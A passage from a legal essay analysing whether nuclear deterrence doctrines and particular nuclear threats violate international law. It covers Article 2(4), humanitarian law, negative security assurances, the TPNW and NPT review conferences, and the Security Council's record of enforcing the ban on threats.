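The ruling combines three requirements that other lawyers treat separately: a target, a demand and immediacy. Few writers still think a threat requires a demand. The judges said their conclusion would hold even if Trident could be used at short notice against an "arguably identifiable target state", so the ruling depends less on Britain's failure to name an enemy than on the absence of a crisis. But a threat can be specific without being immediate. A man who tells his neighbour that he will burn her house down if she ever testifies against him has threatened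 her, even if no trial is planned.

Moxley, an American lawyer who opposes nuclear weapons, also criticizes the High Court's use of a speech by Lord Murray, a former Lord Advocate. The judges relied on Murray's statement that a routine Trident patrol is not a threat in law, but they did not quote his next sentence, in which he said that missiles targeted at an opponent's key military installations would on the face of it be a threat. Britain's missiles were not pointed at anyone in 1999, but Moxley considers this symbolic because the targets remained in the computers.

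Moxley also objects, more convincingly, that the judges did not test Trident for necessity and proportionality, as paragraph 48 of the 1996 opinion requires, but simply assumed that it complied. The judges had assumed that the force envisaged would be indiscriminate, but treated this as irrelevant because they saw no threat. Paragraph 48 does not require a deterrent to have an immediate target.

The claim that doctrines have no target also looks weak when one reads them in context, as Hood and Cormier do with other statements. When Vladimir Putin warned "any potential aggressor" in February 2022, they concluded from the circumstances that he meant the NATO states. The same method would identify Russia as the main target of Britain's submarines. Some official texts explicitly name a target. The American Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 refers generally to deterring "a range of adversaries",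 but it also contains a warning to North Korea that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would mean the end of the regime in Pyongyang.

India's nuclear doctrine of 2003 names no enemy. Two lawyers, Isha Jain and Bhavesh Seth, argue that it is nevertheless a threat to Pakistan, given the long conflict between the two countries, and an unlawful one because it promises "massive" retaliation. They are probably right about the target. But a strict requirement of a target would make India's doctrine a threat because everyone knows whom it is meant for, while excusing a more aggressive doctrine because its owner has several enemies. It makes more sense to accept that most nuclear powers have identifiable targets and to judge them by what they threaten to do.

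### Would the use be unlawful?

Some lawyers think that no use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. Smith (2018), in *Post-1996 Scholarly Interpretations of the Legal Status of Threat of Force*, concludes that nuclear threats are "always unlawful" and that deterrence policies are continuing unlawful threats. Smith reasons that nuclear weapons kill indiscriminately and that the risk of escalation is too great for any use to be proportionate. Burroughs, who sets aside "marginal cases", argues slightly more narrowly that even a defensive use would violate humanitarian law in typical scenarios. He adds that first use would fail the tests of necessity and proportionality in many circumstances, perhaps all.

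Their opponents point to limited uses, such as the strike on warships at sea that Britain described to the Court. A paper from the Center for Global Security Research, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, accepts that using nuclear weapons for "simple mass slaughter" would be illegal, but asks whether every possible use must be.

The limited cases are enough to refute Smith's universal claim. A small weapon exploded over a fleet in mid-ocean might kill few or no civilians, and escalation is a serious risk but not a certainty. The Court told states to take that risk into account but did not say it was decisive.

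But the Court's test depends on the use a state intends, so a state cannot defend its deterrent by describing a strike that it has no plans or suitable weapons to carry out. As Moxley observes, warheads of 100 to 120 kilotons are not the small weapons that Britain and the United States defended before the Court. Even if a strike on a warship would be lawful, that would not justify a plan to fire such warheads at Moscow.

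The threat at the centre of deterrence, to retaliate after a nuclear attack, is also harder to justify as self-defence than it first appears. Force is necessary if it helps to stop an attack or prevent another. Retaliation against missile bases and command posts might do that, but destroying the attacker's cities after one's own have been destroyed would mostly be punishment. A country that used a small nuclear weapon against an army about to overrun it would at least be fighting the invasion. Using nuclear weapons first against that army is therefore easier to justify as self-defence than retaliating against cities, although many people regard a promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the more restrained policy.

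### Does humanitarian law count?

The fourth premise is much easier to prove if a breach of humanitarian law is enough to make a threat unlawful. In paragraph 47 of its opinion, the Court says that a threat is illegal if the threatened force would be illegal "for whatever reason", which Burroughs thinks could include humanitarian law. He adds that Article 2(4) forbids threats inconsistent with the purposes of the United Nations, which include solving humanitarian problems and promoting human rights.

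The wording of the opinion favours a narrower reading. The phrase "for whatever reason" appears in a sentence about the notions of threat and use of force under Article 2(4). In paragraph 48, the Court left humanitarian law out of its list of what would make deterrence unlawful, and it described the result as unlawful "under the law of the Charter". The phrase therefore probably means "on whichever of the Charter's grounds".

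In paragraph 78, the Court said that threatening to use weapons in breach of humanitarian law also violates that law. Gro Nystuen, a Norwegian lawyer, objects that humanitarian law contains no such general rule. In Hood and Cormier's account of her argument, the law bans only threats to leave no survivors and threats of violence meant mainly to terrorise civilians. They note that the Court gave no reasons for its broader statement and that many commentators have accepted it uncritically. They regard the law as unsettled.

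Burroughs defends the Court but concedes that the basis for its statement is unclear and not readily found in treaties or earlier cases. He suggests that the two specific bans reflect a general principle that nobody may threaten to do what is prohibited. He also notes that the Genocide Convention punishes incitement, conspiracy and attempts but does not mention threats, yet it seems very doubtful that a credible threat of genocide is lawful.

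Nystuen's argument is stronger. If every threat to break humanitarian law were already illegal, the states that wrote the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions would have had little need to forbid two specific kinds. The International Law Commission wrote in 2001 that some rules "specifically prohibit threats", which implies that others do not. The genocide example is less of a problem for this view than it looks, because a threat to exterminate another country's people by armed force would violate Article 2(4) anyway.

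The dispute makes little difference for most nuclear threats, because a plan to destroy a country's cities in reply to an invasion would normally fail the test of proportionality in self-defence even without humanitarian law. The dispute matters in the extreme case, where a state facing destruction might plausibly claim that only a strike on a city could save it. If Nystuen is right, the state could threaten that strike in peacetime without violating humanitarian law, although carrying it out would be a war crime.

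### What published doctrines threaten

States' official texts differ most clearly in the event that they say could lead to nuclear use.

| State and date of text | Trigger |
|---|---|
| China, since 1964 | A nuclear attack only |
| India, 2003 | A nuclear attack, or a major biological or chemical attack |
| France, 2020 | A threat to its vital interests, which it does not define |
| Britain, 2021 | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies |
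| United States, 2022 | Extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests or those of allies and partners |
| North Korea, 2022 | A nuclear attack, an attack on its leadership or a grave conventional attack, including some attacks it judges to be imminent |
| Russia, 2024 | A nuclear attack, an attack with other weapons of mass destruction, or a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territorial integrity or those of Belarus |

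Pakistan has published no comparable document and refuses to rule out using nuclear weapons first.

A policy of using nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack meets the requirement of an armed attack, but the scale of the reply may be unlawful. India promises retaliation "designed to inflict unacceptable damage", whereas self-defence permits only the force needed to stop the attack. Retaliation on India's terms might stay within that limit, but nothing in the doctrine requires it to. India also keeps the option of a nuclear reply to chemical weapons, which is harder to justify because conventional forces could usually deal with the attacker.

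A threat to use nuclear weapons to protect "vital interests" is harder to justify as self-defence. A country might regard its oil supply or a shipping route as vital, and another state could endanger either without an armed attack. France and the United States can answer that they mean to act only in self-defence, but Britain's text is easier to defend because it includes that limit. All three leave open how much force they would use.

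A large conventional invasion is an armed attack, so a state may lawfully threaten to resist it. Whether it may threaten to use nuclear weapons depends on whether anything less would work. Until 2024, Russia's doctrine limited nuclear use against a conventional attack to aggression that put "the very existence of the state" in jeopardy, which closely matched the extreme case the Court had left undecided. The November 2024 revision lowered the threshold to a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity. A country can lose a province and survive, so Russia now threatens nuclear use in situations the Court's exception does not cover. Russia also claims Ukrainian land as its own, and Ukraine's attempts to recover it are not armed attacks on Russia.

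The same revision treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in it or supports it. Russia published this during its war with Ukraine, a non-nuclear neighbour that the United States, Britain and France were arming. Russia therefore seems to have aimed the text at particular states rather than at the world at large.

### Particular threats

Threats made in a crisis usually have an obvious target, so the main defence of general doctrines does not apply to them. In January 2016, days after a North Korean nuclear test, the United States flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea. It called its activities a response to "recent provocative action by North Korea". Hood and Cormier read the flight as a threat to use nuclear weapons if the tests continued. Because a test is not an armed attack, they conclude that the United States could not justify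 the threat as defence of South Korea and therefore violated Article 2(4).

That conclusion follows if the message was "stop testing or we strike". But the flight could equally have meant "do not imagine that your new weapon lets you attack South Korea". Hood and Cormier's own rule allows a state to threaten force against a future armed attack if that force would be necessary and proportionate. The American statement fits either message, and because the bomber also carries conventional weapons, its use does not show whether the threatened force was nuclear. The flight was probably a threat, but it is less certain than they suggest that the threat was unlawful.

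President Trump's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2017 is easier to judge. He said that if the United States were forced to defend itself or its allies, it would have to "totally destroy" North Korea. Defending itself or its allies would be a lawful reason to use force, but the force he threatened was unlawful because almost no attack could make the destruction of a whole country proportionate. Trump did not mention nuclear weapons, but they were the obvious means. The remaining question is whether he was serious. Stürchler thinks that inflammatory speeches are seldom enough for a credible threat, while Smith considers this one both serious and illegal, partly because nuclear force is so severe. But the severity of the force does not show that Trump intended to use it. Better evidence of credibility is that he had the power to order the attack and made the threat during a crisis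 over North Korea's missile tests.

In a speech on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, Putin made two threats. In one, he said that Russia was a powerful nuclear state and warned that anyone who attacked it directly would face "defeat and ominous consequences". Hood and Cormier analyse this threat and find it unlawful because Putin seemed to promise a nuclear response to any attack, when conventional forces could repel most of them. A defender of Russia could reply that "ominous consequences" is too vague to show what force he had in mind.

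The other passage is harder to defend. Putin told those "who may be tempted to interfere" with the invasion that Russia would respond at once, with consequences they had never seen in their history. But states that came to Ukraine's aid would have been exercising the right of collective self-defence under Article 51, and Russia had no right to use force against them for doing so. The threat was therefore unlawful whatever weapons Putin meant, and regardless of whether a strike would have been proportionate.

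On 21 September 2022, as Russia prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, Putin said that Russia would use "all weapon systems available to us" if its territorial integrity were threatened, and that this was not a bluff. Hood and Cormier treat this as a threat against Ukraine and, because the two countries were already at war, assess it only under humanitarian law. They find that it broke neither of the two specific bans and was too vague for anyone to say whether the threatened strike would have spared civilians.

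The Charter probably still applies once a war has begun. Burroughs argues that a threat to use nuclear weapons as part of an aggressive attack is illegal under Article 2(4), and applies this to the threats Russia made in support of its invasion. On that view, the vagueness of September's threat does not prevent it from being illegal. Russia was the aggressor, and to the extent that it was threatening force to keep Ukrainian land, no amount of force would have been lawful. The threat would have been harder to judge if it had concerned only an attack on Russia's own recognised territory.

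In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus. Pakistan's National Security Committee replied that it would treat any diversion of its share as an act of war and respond across the "complete spectrum of national power". Days later the railways minister, Hanif Abbasi, said that Pakistan's missiles and nuclear warheads were not for display and were aimed at India. Abbasi did not set nuclear policy, but he made explicit what the committee had implied. Depriving a country of water could cause enormous harm, but most lawyers would not call it an armed attack, so a threat to answer it with force, let alone nuclear force, fails the linkage rule.

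On 1 August 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions". He was responding to Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, who had alluded online to a Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike automatically. Trump did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. He presented the order as a precaution in case Medvedev's remarks were more than words, which suggests a defensive trigger, but he did not indicate what the submarines might do. The Kremlin played down the announcement, saying that American submarines were always on combat duty.

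## What else have states promised about nuclear threats?

The Charter bans threats of every kind of armed force, but lawyers still disagree about how the ban applies to nuclear doctrines. Many governments have therefore sought promises that specifically mention nuclear threats. Some nuclear-armed states have made such promises, usually with exceptions. Most states without nuclear weapons have signed or joined a treaty that forbids all nuclear threats.

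### Promises to states without nuclear weapons

In a negative security assurance, a nuclear-armed state promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain other states, and sometimes not to threaten them either. Non-nuclear states began asking for these promises in the 1960s, during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which required them to forgo nuclear weapons while five states kept theirs. They gained some leverage in 1995, when the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. Each of the five recognised nuclear powers issued an assurance that April, and the parties agreed to the extension. Only China's assurance covered threats as well as use. The United States and Britain extended theirs to cover threats in 2010.

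Hood and Cormier place the nine nuclear-armed states on a spectrum by what each has promised about threats, and ask which promises are binding.

| State | Promise about nuclear threats | Exceptions | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Will not threaten any non-nuclear state | None | Probably |
| Pakistan | Will not threaten any non-nuclear state | None | Doubtful |
| Britain | Will not threaten non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT | May review the promise if other weapons of mass destruction or new technologies pose a threat | Unclear |
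| United States | Will not threaten non-nuclear states that comply with the NPT | None beyond the compliance condition | Unclear |
| India | Will not threaten non-nuclear states | States aligned with a nuclear power | Unclear |
| North Korea | Will not threaten non-nuclear states | States that join a nuclear power in aggression or an attack on it | Unclear |
| France | None, only a promise about use | | Yes for use, according to France |
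| Russia | None, only a promise about use | | Unclear |
| Israel | None | | |

China and Pakistan use similar words in their promises, but China is giving up more. Pakistan's arsenal exists to deter India, which has nuclear weapons, so Pakistan gives up little by making a promise to everybody else. China's promise covers Japan, South Korea and Australia, which are American allies and could fight against China in a war over Taiwan.

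Including India in the table is generous, because its promise about threats comes from a draft doctrine of 1999. Hood and Cormier treat the Indian cabinet as having confirmed that promise in 2003, but in the summary it published that year, the cabinet promised only not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states.

The American and British condition matters most for states that the two governments regard as dangerous. In 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found that Iran had breached its obligations. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the United States could now say that its promise does not protect Iran. The assurance names no one to decide whether a state has complied, so in practice the state making the promise decides.

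It is also unclear which American promise is current. The United States has usually restated its assurance in a nuclear posture review, most recently in 2022. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a reference work for diplomats, notes that the present administration has suggested it will not conduct another review, and instead reprints parts of the 2018 review from President Trump's first term. The 2022 review left out a right the United States had reserved in 2018 to adjust the assurance if other states developed new non-nuclear means of strategic attack.

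A government can bind itself by a public statement, without a treaty, if it intends to. The International Court of Justice established this in 1974, when it held France to its announcement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Whether an assurance is binding therefore depends on whether the government intended to be bound. France said in 2023 that it considered its 1995 assurance binding. Hood and Cormier infer that China also intends to be bound, because its statements have been firm and consistent over decades. They doubt that Pakistan considers itself bound, because Pakistan often follows its pledge with a proposal to turn it into a binding treaty.

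Britain long maintained that its assurance was only political. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States reaffirmed their assurances in a joint statement, and in the next sentence referred to their "legally binding obligations" under other agreements. That contrast suggests that at least Britain and the United States wanted to distinguish their assurances from their legal obligations.

If France may not lawfully use nuclear weapons against a protected state, whether it may threaten to use them depends on how the linkage rule is read. The rule could make a threat illegal when the force would break any rule of international law, or only when it would break the Charter. The second reading fits the Court's opinion better, and it leaves France some freedom to threaten states that it has promised not to attack with nuclear weapons.

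### Nuclear-weapon-free zones

Five regional treaties ban nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific, Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia. Each has a protocol that commits the five recognised nuclear powers, once they ratify it, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Ratification makes clear that a government intends to be legally bound by this promise.

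All five powers have ratified the Latin American protocol. China, France, Russia and Britain have also ratified those for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, which the United States has signed but not ratified. As of January 2026, according to Hood and Cormier, none of the five had ratified the protocol for Southeast Asia. It would require more than the others, because the nuclear powers would have to promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons anywhere within the zone, which includes large areas of sea. A nuclear power that ratified it could not make a nuclear threat against an enemy's submarine there, even if the enemy also had nuclear weapons. The protocols are open only to the five, so they do not bind India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel.

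Several powers also attached declarations when they joined the protocols. France has ratified four, each with the same reservation of its right of self-defence that it made for Latin America. This reservation removes much of the promise's value, because the Charter already forbids nuclear threats that cannot be justified as self-defence. A state in the zone therefore gains little beyond a clearer text to cite against France.

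Britain's reservations to the South Pacific and African protocols are narrower. The promise does not bind Britain if a member of the zone, in association or alliance with a nuclear power, attacks Britain, its allies or a state it has committed itself to defend. Nor does it bind Britain if the member is in material breach of its own non-proliferation obligations under the zone treaty. If Fiji kept to the treaty but attacked British forces on its own, Britain would still have to refrain from nuclear threats, even if it could somehow show that they met the Charter's conditions for self-defence. This concession is real but easy to make, because Britain is most unlikely to need nuclear weapons against Fiji.

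### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, some of its nuclear weapons were in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. The three countries agreed to give them up. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum with each country on 5 December 1994. People usually call the three documents the Budapest Memorandum.

The three powers promised to refrain from the threat or use of force against each country's territorial integrity or political independence. Lawyers dispute whether the memorandums are legally binding. The dispute makes little difference for threats because, as Hood and Cormier observe, the clause only repeats Article 2(4), which already bound all the signatories.

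The clause on nuclear weapons in Ukraine's memorandum promises not to use them against Ukraine, but does not mention threats. It also makes an exception for an attack that Ukraine carries out in association or alliance with a nuclear-weapon state. Russia could try to use that exception now, since it regards Ukraine's Western suppliers as participants in the war. The argument should fail, because a country defending itself against an invasion is not carrying out an attack in the memorandum's sense. But the memorandum does not provide for a court to rule on the question. If Ukraine suffers nuclear aggression or is threatened with it, the other signatories have promised only to seek action from the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

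### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) contains the broadest ban. Under Article 1(1)(d), each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The treaty makes no exception for self-defence, for reprisals or for a state whose survival is at stake, a case the International Court of Justice had been unable to decide in 1996.

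A UN conference adopted the treaty in July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force in 2021. All nine nuclear-armed states were absent, and none has signed it. By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

None of the treaty's parties has nuclear weapons, but their promise not to threaten anyone with them still has some effect because the treaty also forbids parties to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do what it bans. A party therefore cannot ask an ally to make nuclear threats on its behalf. This is a large part of why NATO's members and other states that rely on American nuclear protection have not joined.

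The parties have also used their meetings to condemn other states' threats. They first met in Vienna in June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine. In their declaration, quoted by Wilkins, a journalist at Common Dreams, they condemned all nuclear threats, "whether they be explicit or implicit and irrespective of the circumstances". They did not name Russia, which some critics thought evasive, but the wording let them condemn both Putin's speeches and the implicit threat in NATO's deterrent.

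The TPNW's parties also declared that any threat to use nuclear weapons violates international law, including the Charter. The Court had not gone that far in 1996. A treaty's parties can settle its meaning through their later practice, but only if that practice shows that they all agree. The TPNW has 75 parties and the Charter has 193, so the declaration is evidence of many governments' reading of Article 2(4) but does not settle its meaning.

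At the treaty's first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, the parties criticised deterrence itself. Their declaration challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies", which they said create unacceptable risks and undermine disarmament and global security (Jiji Press, 2026, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*). They were arguing that deterrence is dangerous, which a government could accept without thinking it illegal. The parties adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, 2026, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*). Consensus was easier to reach because the states that disagree had not joined. Another 46 states attended as observers, according to *核兵器は人類の脅威 なくす決意新たに* (洞口, 2026), a report in the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper. Japan,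 which relies on American nuclear protection, did not send a delegation.

On the day the treaty was adopted, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend ever to join it and that their legal obligations had not changed. In October 2018 all five recognised nuclear powers stated that the treaty would not bind them and that they did not accept that it contributed to customary law. India and Pakistan have taken the same position.

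They are right that a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. They also have a strong case that no ban exists under customary law, because the states it would most affect object to it. Even if a customary rule formed among other states, a state that had objected consistently from the start could claim an exemption.

In Vienna the parties said they wanted to build a "robust global peremptory norm" against nuclear weapons. A peremptory norm, such as the ban on genocide, binds every state, and no state can exempt itself by objecting. But a rule becomes peremptory only when the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such. Not every government has to agree, but the condition probably can't be met while the nuclear powers and most of their allies reject the rule.

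### The G20 and the Human Rights Committee

In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, declared in Bali that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible". The group includes six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China and India), and the sentence they accepted has no exception for self-defence. The G20 repeated it in New Delhi in 2023.

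Taken literally, the Bali declaration's sentence calling nuclear threats "inadmissible" condemns deterrence, but the six nuclear-armed G20 governments almost certainly did not mean that. In January 2022 the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war", and none of the six changed its doctrine after Bali to remove the threat of nuclear use. A G20 declaration is also a political text, and "inadmissible" has no settled legal meaning. The sentence is more useful for criticising particular threats, since Russia accepted it less than two months after Putin said he was not bluffing.

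The other statement comes from the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. *General Comment 36*, the committee's 2018 explanation of the right to life, says that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may amount to an international crime. All the nuclear-armed states except China are parties to the covenant, although North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997. General comments are not binding, but courts and governments often consult them.

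Unlike humanitarian law, the covenant clearly applies in peacetime. But it forbids taking life arbitrarily, and a threat alone kills nobody, so the committee needed to explain why a threat breaches the covenant, and it said little about this. It also described nuclear weapons as "indiscriminate in effect", a description that Britain and the United States had disputed before the Court. A government that rejects this description has little reason to accept the committee's conclusion.

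### The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the only forum in which the five recognised nuclear powers regularly negotiate about assurances with nearly all the states that want them. Its parties met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Before the conference, the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* argued that the wars against Ukraine and Iran, in which nuclear-armed states attacked non-nuclear ones, highlighted the failure to agree on binding assurances. The wars explain why demand for assurances has grown. An assurance about nuclear weapons could have forbidden the nuclear threats Russia made to protect its invasion, but it would not have forbidden either attack, since both were conventional.

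China supported the demand. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for a treaty in which the nuclear powers would promise each other not to use nuclear weapons first, and for a legal instrument giving assurances to non-nuclear states. China has already made both promises on its own, so these agreements would mainly constrain the other nuclear powers.

The conference moved in the opposite direction. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated four revisions of a final document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the last revision dropped the first draft's references to no first use and its expressions of concern about extended deterrence, in which a nuclear power promises to protect its allies with its own weapons. It also cut or diluted stronger wording on legally binding assurances.

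*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that on 22 May Viet gave up on reaching consensus, even on the weaker text, after disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The American delegate said the United States had been prepared to accept the last draft, which is not surprising, because the draft would not have required it to promise anything new about threats.

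### Which threats have nuclear-armed states given up?

Nuclear-armed states have mostly renounced threats they had little reason to make. Their promises cover states without nuclear weapons but tend to exclude those most likely to fight a war with them. India excludes states aligned with a nuclear power. North Korea excludes states that attack alongside a nuclear power, as does Britain in its reservations to nuclear-weapon-free zone treaties. The United States and Britain exclude states that break the NPT. China is the main exception, because its unconditional promise covers several of its likely opponents.

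In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France condemned threats to use nuclear weapons for "military coercion, intimidation, and blackmail", while saying that their own weapons served to deter aggression. The distinction between coercion and deterrence is reasonable, but each government can describe its own threats as defensive, as Putin did when he presented his as a warning to aggressors.

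Hood and Cormier suggest that all nine nuclear-armed states could agree not to be the first to threaten nuclear use. Such a rule might restrain leaders in a crisis, but its drafters would have to decide whether published doctrines count as threats. If they do, nearly every nuclear-armed state has already made one. A rule that applied only to new threats would leave deterrence as it is. That version has a better chance of acceptance, since no nuclear-armed state has ever given up the threat to answer a nuclear attack in kind.

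## How often has the ban on threats been enforced?

The Security Council has condemned a few threats of force, but as of 2007 it had never imposed sanctions for one. Kleczkowska repeats that finding in a 2023 book on how governments respond to threats, and adds no later exception. Nobody can calculate a rate of enforcement, because the number of threats states have made since 1945 is unknown.

### Which threats count

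Kleczkowska counts an act as a possible threat only if some state has called it one. Usually the target does so, as when Eritrea told the Security Council in December 1998 that Ethiopia was "beating the war drums". Sometimes a third state does, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did after Britain and France sent Egypt an ultimatum in 1956. Occasionally the state making the threat admits it. Kleczkowska also accepts phrases such as "threat to invade" and "threat of bombardment", because diplomats seldom use the Charter's exact words.

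Her rule shows what governments consider a threat, regardless of how scholars define it. It also excludes many loose uses of the word because it requires some mention of force. Governments call many things threats, and a 1987 UN conference on disarmament applied the word to environmental damage.

But the rule misses every threat that nobody reports. Kleczkowska wrote her book because of the threats the United States and North Korea exchanged in 2017 and 2018, but by her own account neither government accused the other of breaking the ban. A government that gives in to a threat may prefer to hide it, so the most successful threats are probably among the least likely to be reported. If the threatened attack takes place, the victim complains about the attack rather than the threat, and if it does not, there is often what two lawyers quoted in Kleczkowska's 2023 article call a "collective sigh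 of relief". The rule can also let in propaganda, because it requires only an accusation.

### What happens to a complaint

The Security Council can deal with a complaint under two chapters of the Charter. Under Chapter VI it can investigate the dispute, hear witnesses and make non-binding recommendations for a settlement. Under Chapter VII it can give binding orders if it first finds that the threat of force amounts to a threat to the peace. It could then order troops back from a border before considering sanctions or military action.

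Governments usually ask for much less than this. Many only report the threat, as Libya did in September 1987 after the United States accused it of supplying mines to Iran. Others request a meeting, a condemnation or protection, but seldom say what form the protection should take. Cyprus, for example, asked in 1964 for "appropriate measures" against Turkey. Kleczkowska found few specific requests. In one, Ghana suggested in 1980 that the Council consider sanctions against South Africa.

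She is right that states underuse the Council's powers, but a government that expects a veto gains little by drafting a sanctions resolution. A letter takes almost no effort and puts the accusation on record.

The Security Council usually circulates the letter to its members and does nothing more. It rarely meets when a threat is the only issue, and Kleczkowska found no evidence that it has ever used Chapter VI to try to settle a dispute over a threat. Sometimes its president issues a statement, as in October 2005, when the Council called on Ethiopia and Eritrea to refrain from threatening each other. It has also dealt with threats in several resolutions.

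| Resolution | Threats | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| 186 (1964) | Turkey against Cyprus | Called on all UN members to refrain from threats that could worsen the situation |
| 326 (1973) | Southern Rhodesia against Zambia | Condemned the threats together with an economic blockade |
| 403 (1977) | Southern Rhodesia against Botswana | Condemned the threats together with attacks, murder and kidnapping |
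| 573 (1985) | Israel against Tunisia | Demanded an end to threats after Israel had bombed a target near Tunis |
| 581 (1986) | South Africa against its neighbours | Condemned the threats and treated them as a threat to the peace |
| 949 (1994) | Iraq against Kuwait | Condemned Iraq's troop deployment and ordered it to withdraw the troops |

Kleczkowska cites resolutions 326 and 403 as rare cases in which the Council condemned threats by themselves. They are weak examples because both resolutions also condemned other acts, which in 403 included actual attacks. Neither Zambia nor Botswana specifically mentioned threats of force in the letter that brought its case to the Council. Resolutions 581 and 949 are better examples because threats were their main subject.

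Roscini calls it a misconception that states and international bodies rarely condemn threats. His evidence includes several of these resolutions and many protests by individual governments and regional bodies. The European Parliament, for example, condemned China's 1996 military exercises opposite Taiwan. He also notes that the Council condemned the Iranian president's 2005 call for Israel to be "wiped off the map". Roscini is right that threats often draw criticism, but criticism is a much weaker response than sanctions.

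Kleczkowska quotes Stürchler's 2007 finding that the Council had "never to date initiated or explicitly authorised formal sanctions" in response to a threat of force. The word "explicitly" matters because the Council's 1977 arms embargo on South Africa was partly a response to that country's aggressive policies towards its neighbours, which included threats. But those policies also included armed attacks, and the Council was reacting to apartheid as well, so the embargo was not a penalty for threats as such.

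None of the states that the Council condemned in these resolutions was a permanent member with a veto, and all were politically isolated or had already used force. Southern Rhodesia was an unrecognised breakaway British colony under white-minority rule, South Africa was an international outcast, and Iraq had recently lost a war over Kuwait.

The veto is one reason some states take their complaints to the General Assembly. In 1957 Syria asked the Assembly to investigate Turkish troop movements on its border. The United States replied that an urgent threat to the peace belonged in the Security Council, but Syria objected that the Cold War often hampered the Council's work. The Assembly can only make recommendations, and it has never recommended sanctions over a threat. But it has condemned threats more often than the Council has. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Assembly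 criticised Israel four years in a row for threatening to repeat such attacks, and twice demanded that it withdraw the threats.

Courts have also done little to enforce the ban. Costa Rica asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Nicaragua had threatened it during a border dispute, after Nicaragua's president said that the army had an obligation to protect the area. In 2015 the Court held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's sovereignty and saw no need to decide whether it had also made an unlawful threat. The 2007 award for Guyana against Suriname is unusual because the tribunal ruled on whether there had been an unlawful threat.

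### Iraq and Kuwait, 1994

The Council came closest to enforcing the ban in October 1994. Iraq wanted the Council to lift the sanctions imposed after Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. On 27 September Saddam Hussein said that if Iraqis went hungry, he would "open the world's silos for them". Iraq then gathered 40,000 to 50,000 soldiers about 30 miles from the Kuwaiti border.

On 6 October Kuwait wrote to the Council, calling the Iraqi leadership's statements "a clear and unequivocal threat". It asked the Council to condemn them and tell Iraq not to repeat them. The United States sent forces to the Gulf at once and had at least 36,000 troops ready to respond to an attack. Britain and France also deployed forces.

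On 15 October the Council adopted resolution 949, which demanded that Iraq finish the troop withdrawal it had already begun and never again use its forces to threaten its neighbours. Iraq withdrew the troops but got no relief from sanctions, and in November it recognised Kuwait's sovereignty and the border that a UN commission had drawn.

Nobody knows whether Iraq meant to attack. Some observers thought Saddam was bluffing, while others believed he would have invaded again without the strong American response. If Iraq did mean to attack, the American deployment probably did more to stop it than the resolution did, because Iraq began to withdraw before the Council voted.

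Lawyers disagree about whether the American deployment was itself an unlawful threat. Kleczkowska concludes that it was, because the Council had not authorised force, Iraq had not attacked, and in her view Kuwait had turned to the Council without asking any particular state to defend it. She adds that allowing states to answer threats with threats might lead to an endless spiral.

Roscini thinks such deployments are lawful, because a threatened state may prepare to defend itself and invite others to help. It would be unreasonable, he writes, to expect that it "could not respond in kind". He also says that Kuwait had asked for assistance, as Britain told the Council at the time, though Kleczkowska notes that Britain did not specify the request. In her book, however, Kleczkowska comes close to Roscini's view, accepting that a threatened state may bring in foreign troops, provided that it keeps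 its preparations on its own territory and makes no threats itself.

Roscini's view is more convincing on the defence of Kuwait, because a promise to repel an invasion passes the linkage test. But the United States went further when its ambassador, Madeleine Albright, told the Council that it would take "all appropriate action" if Iraq failed to comply with the resolution. Iraq could have disobeyed by leaving its troops where they were, without attacking anyone. Self-defence would not have justified bombing them for that, so the United States would have needed authority from the Council's earlier resolutions.

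### Kosovo and Iraq: threats the Council profited from

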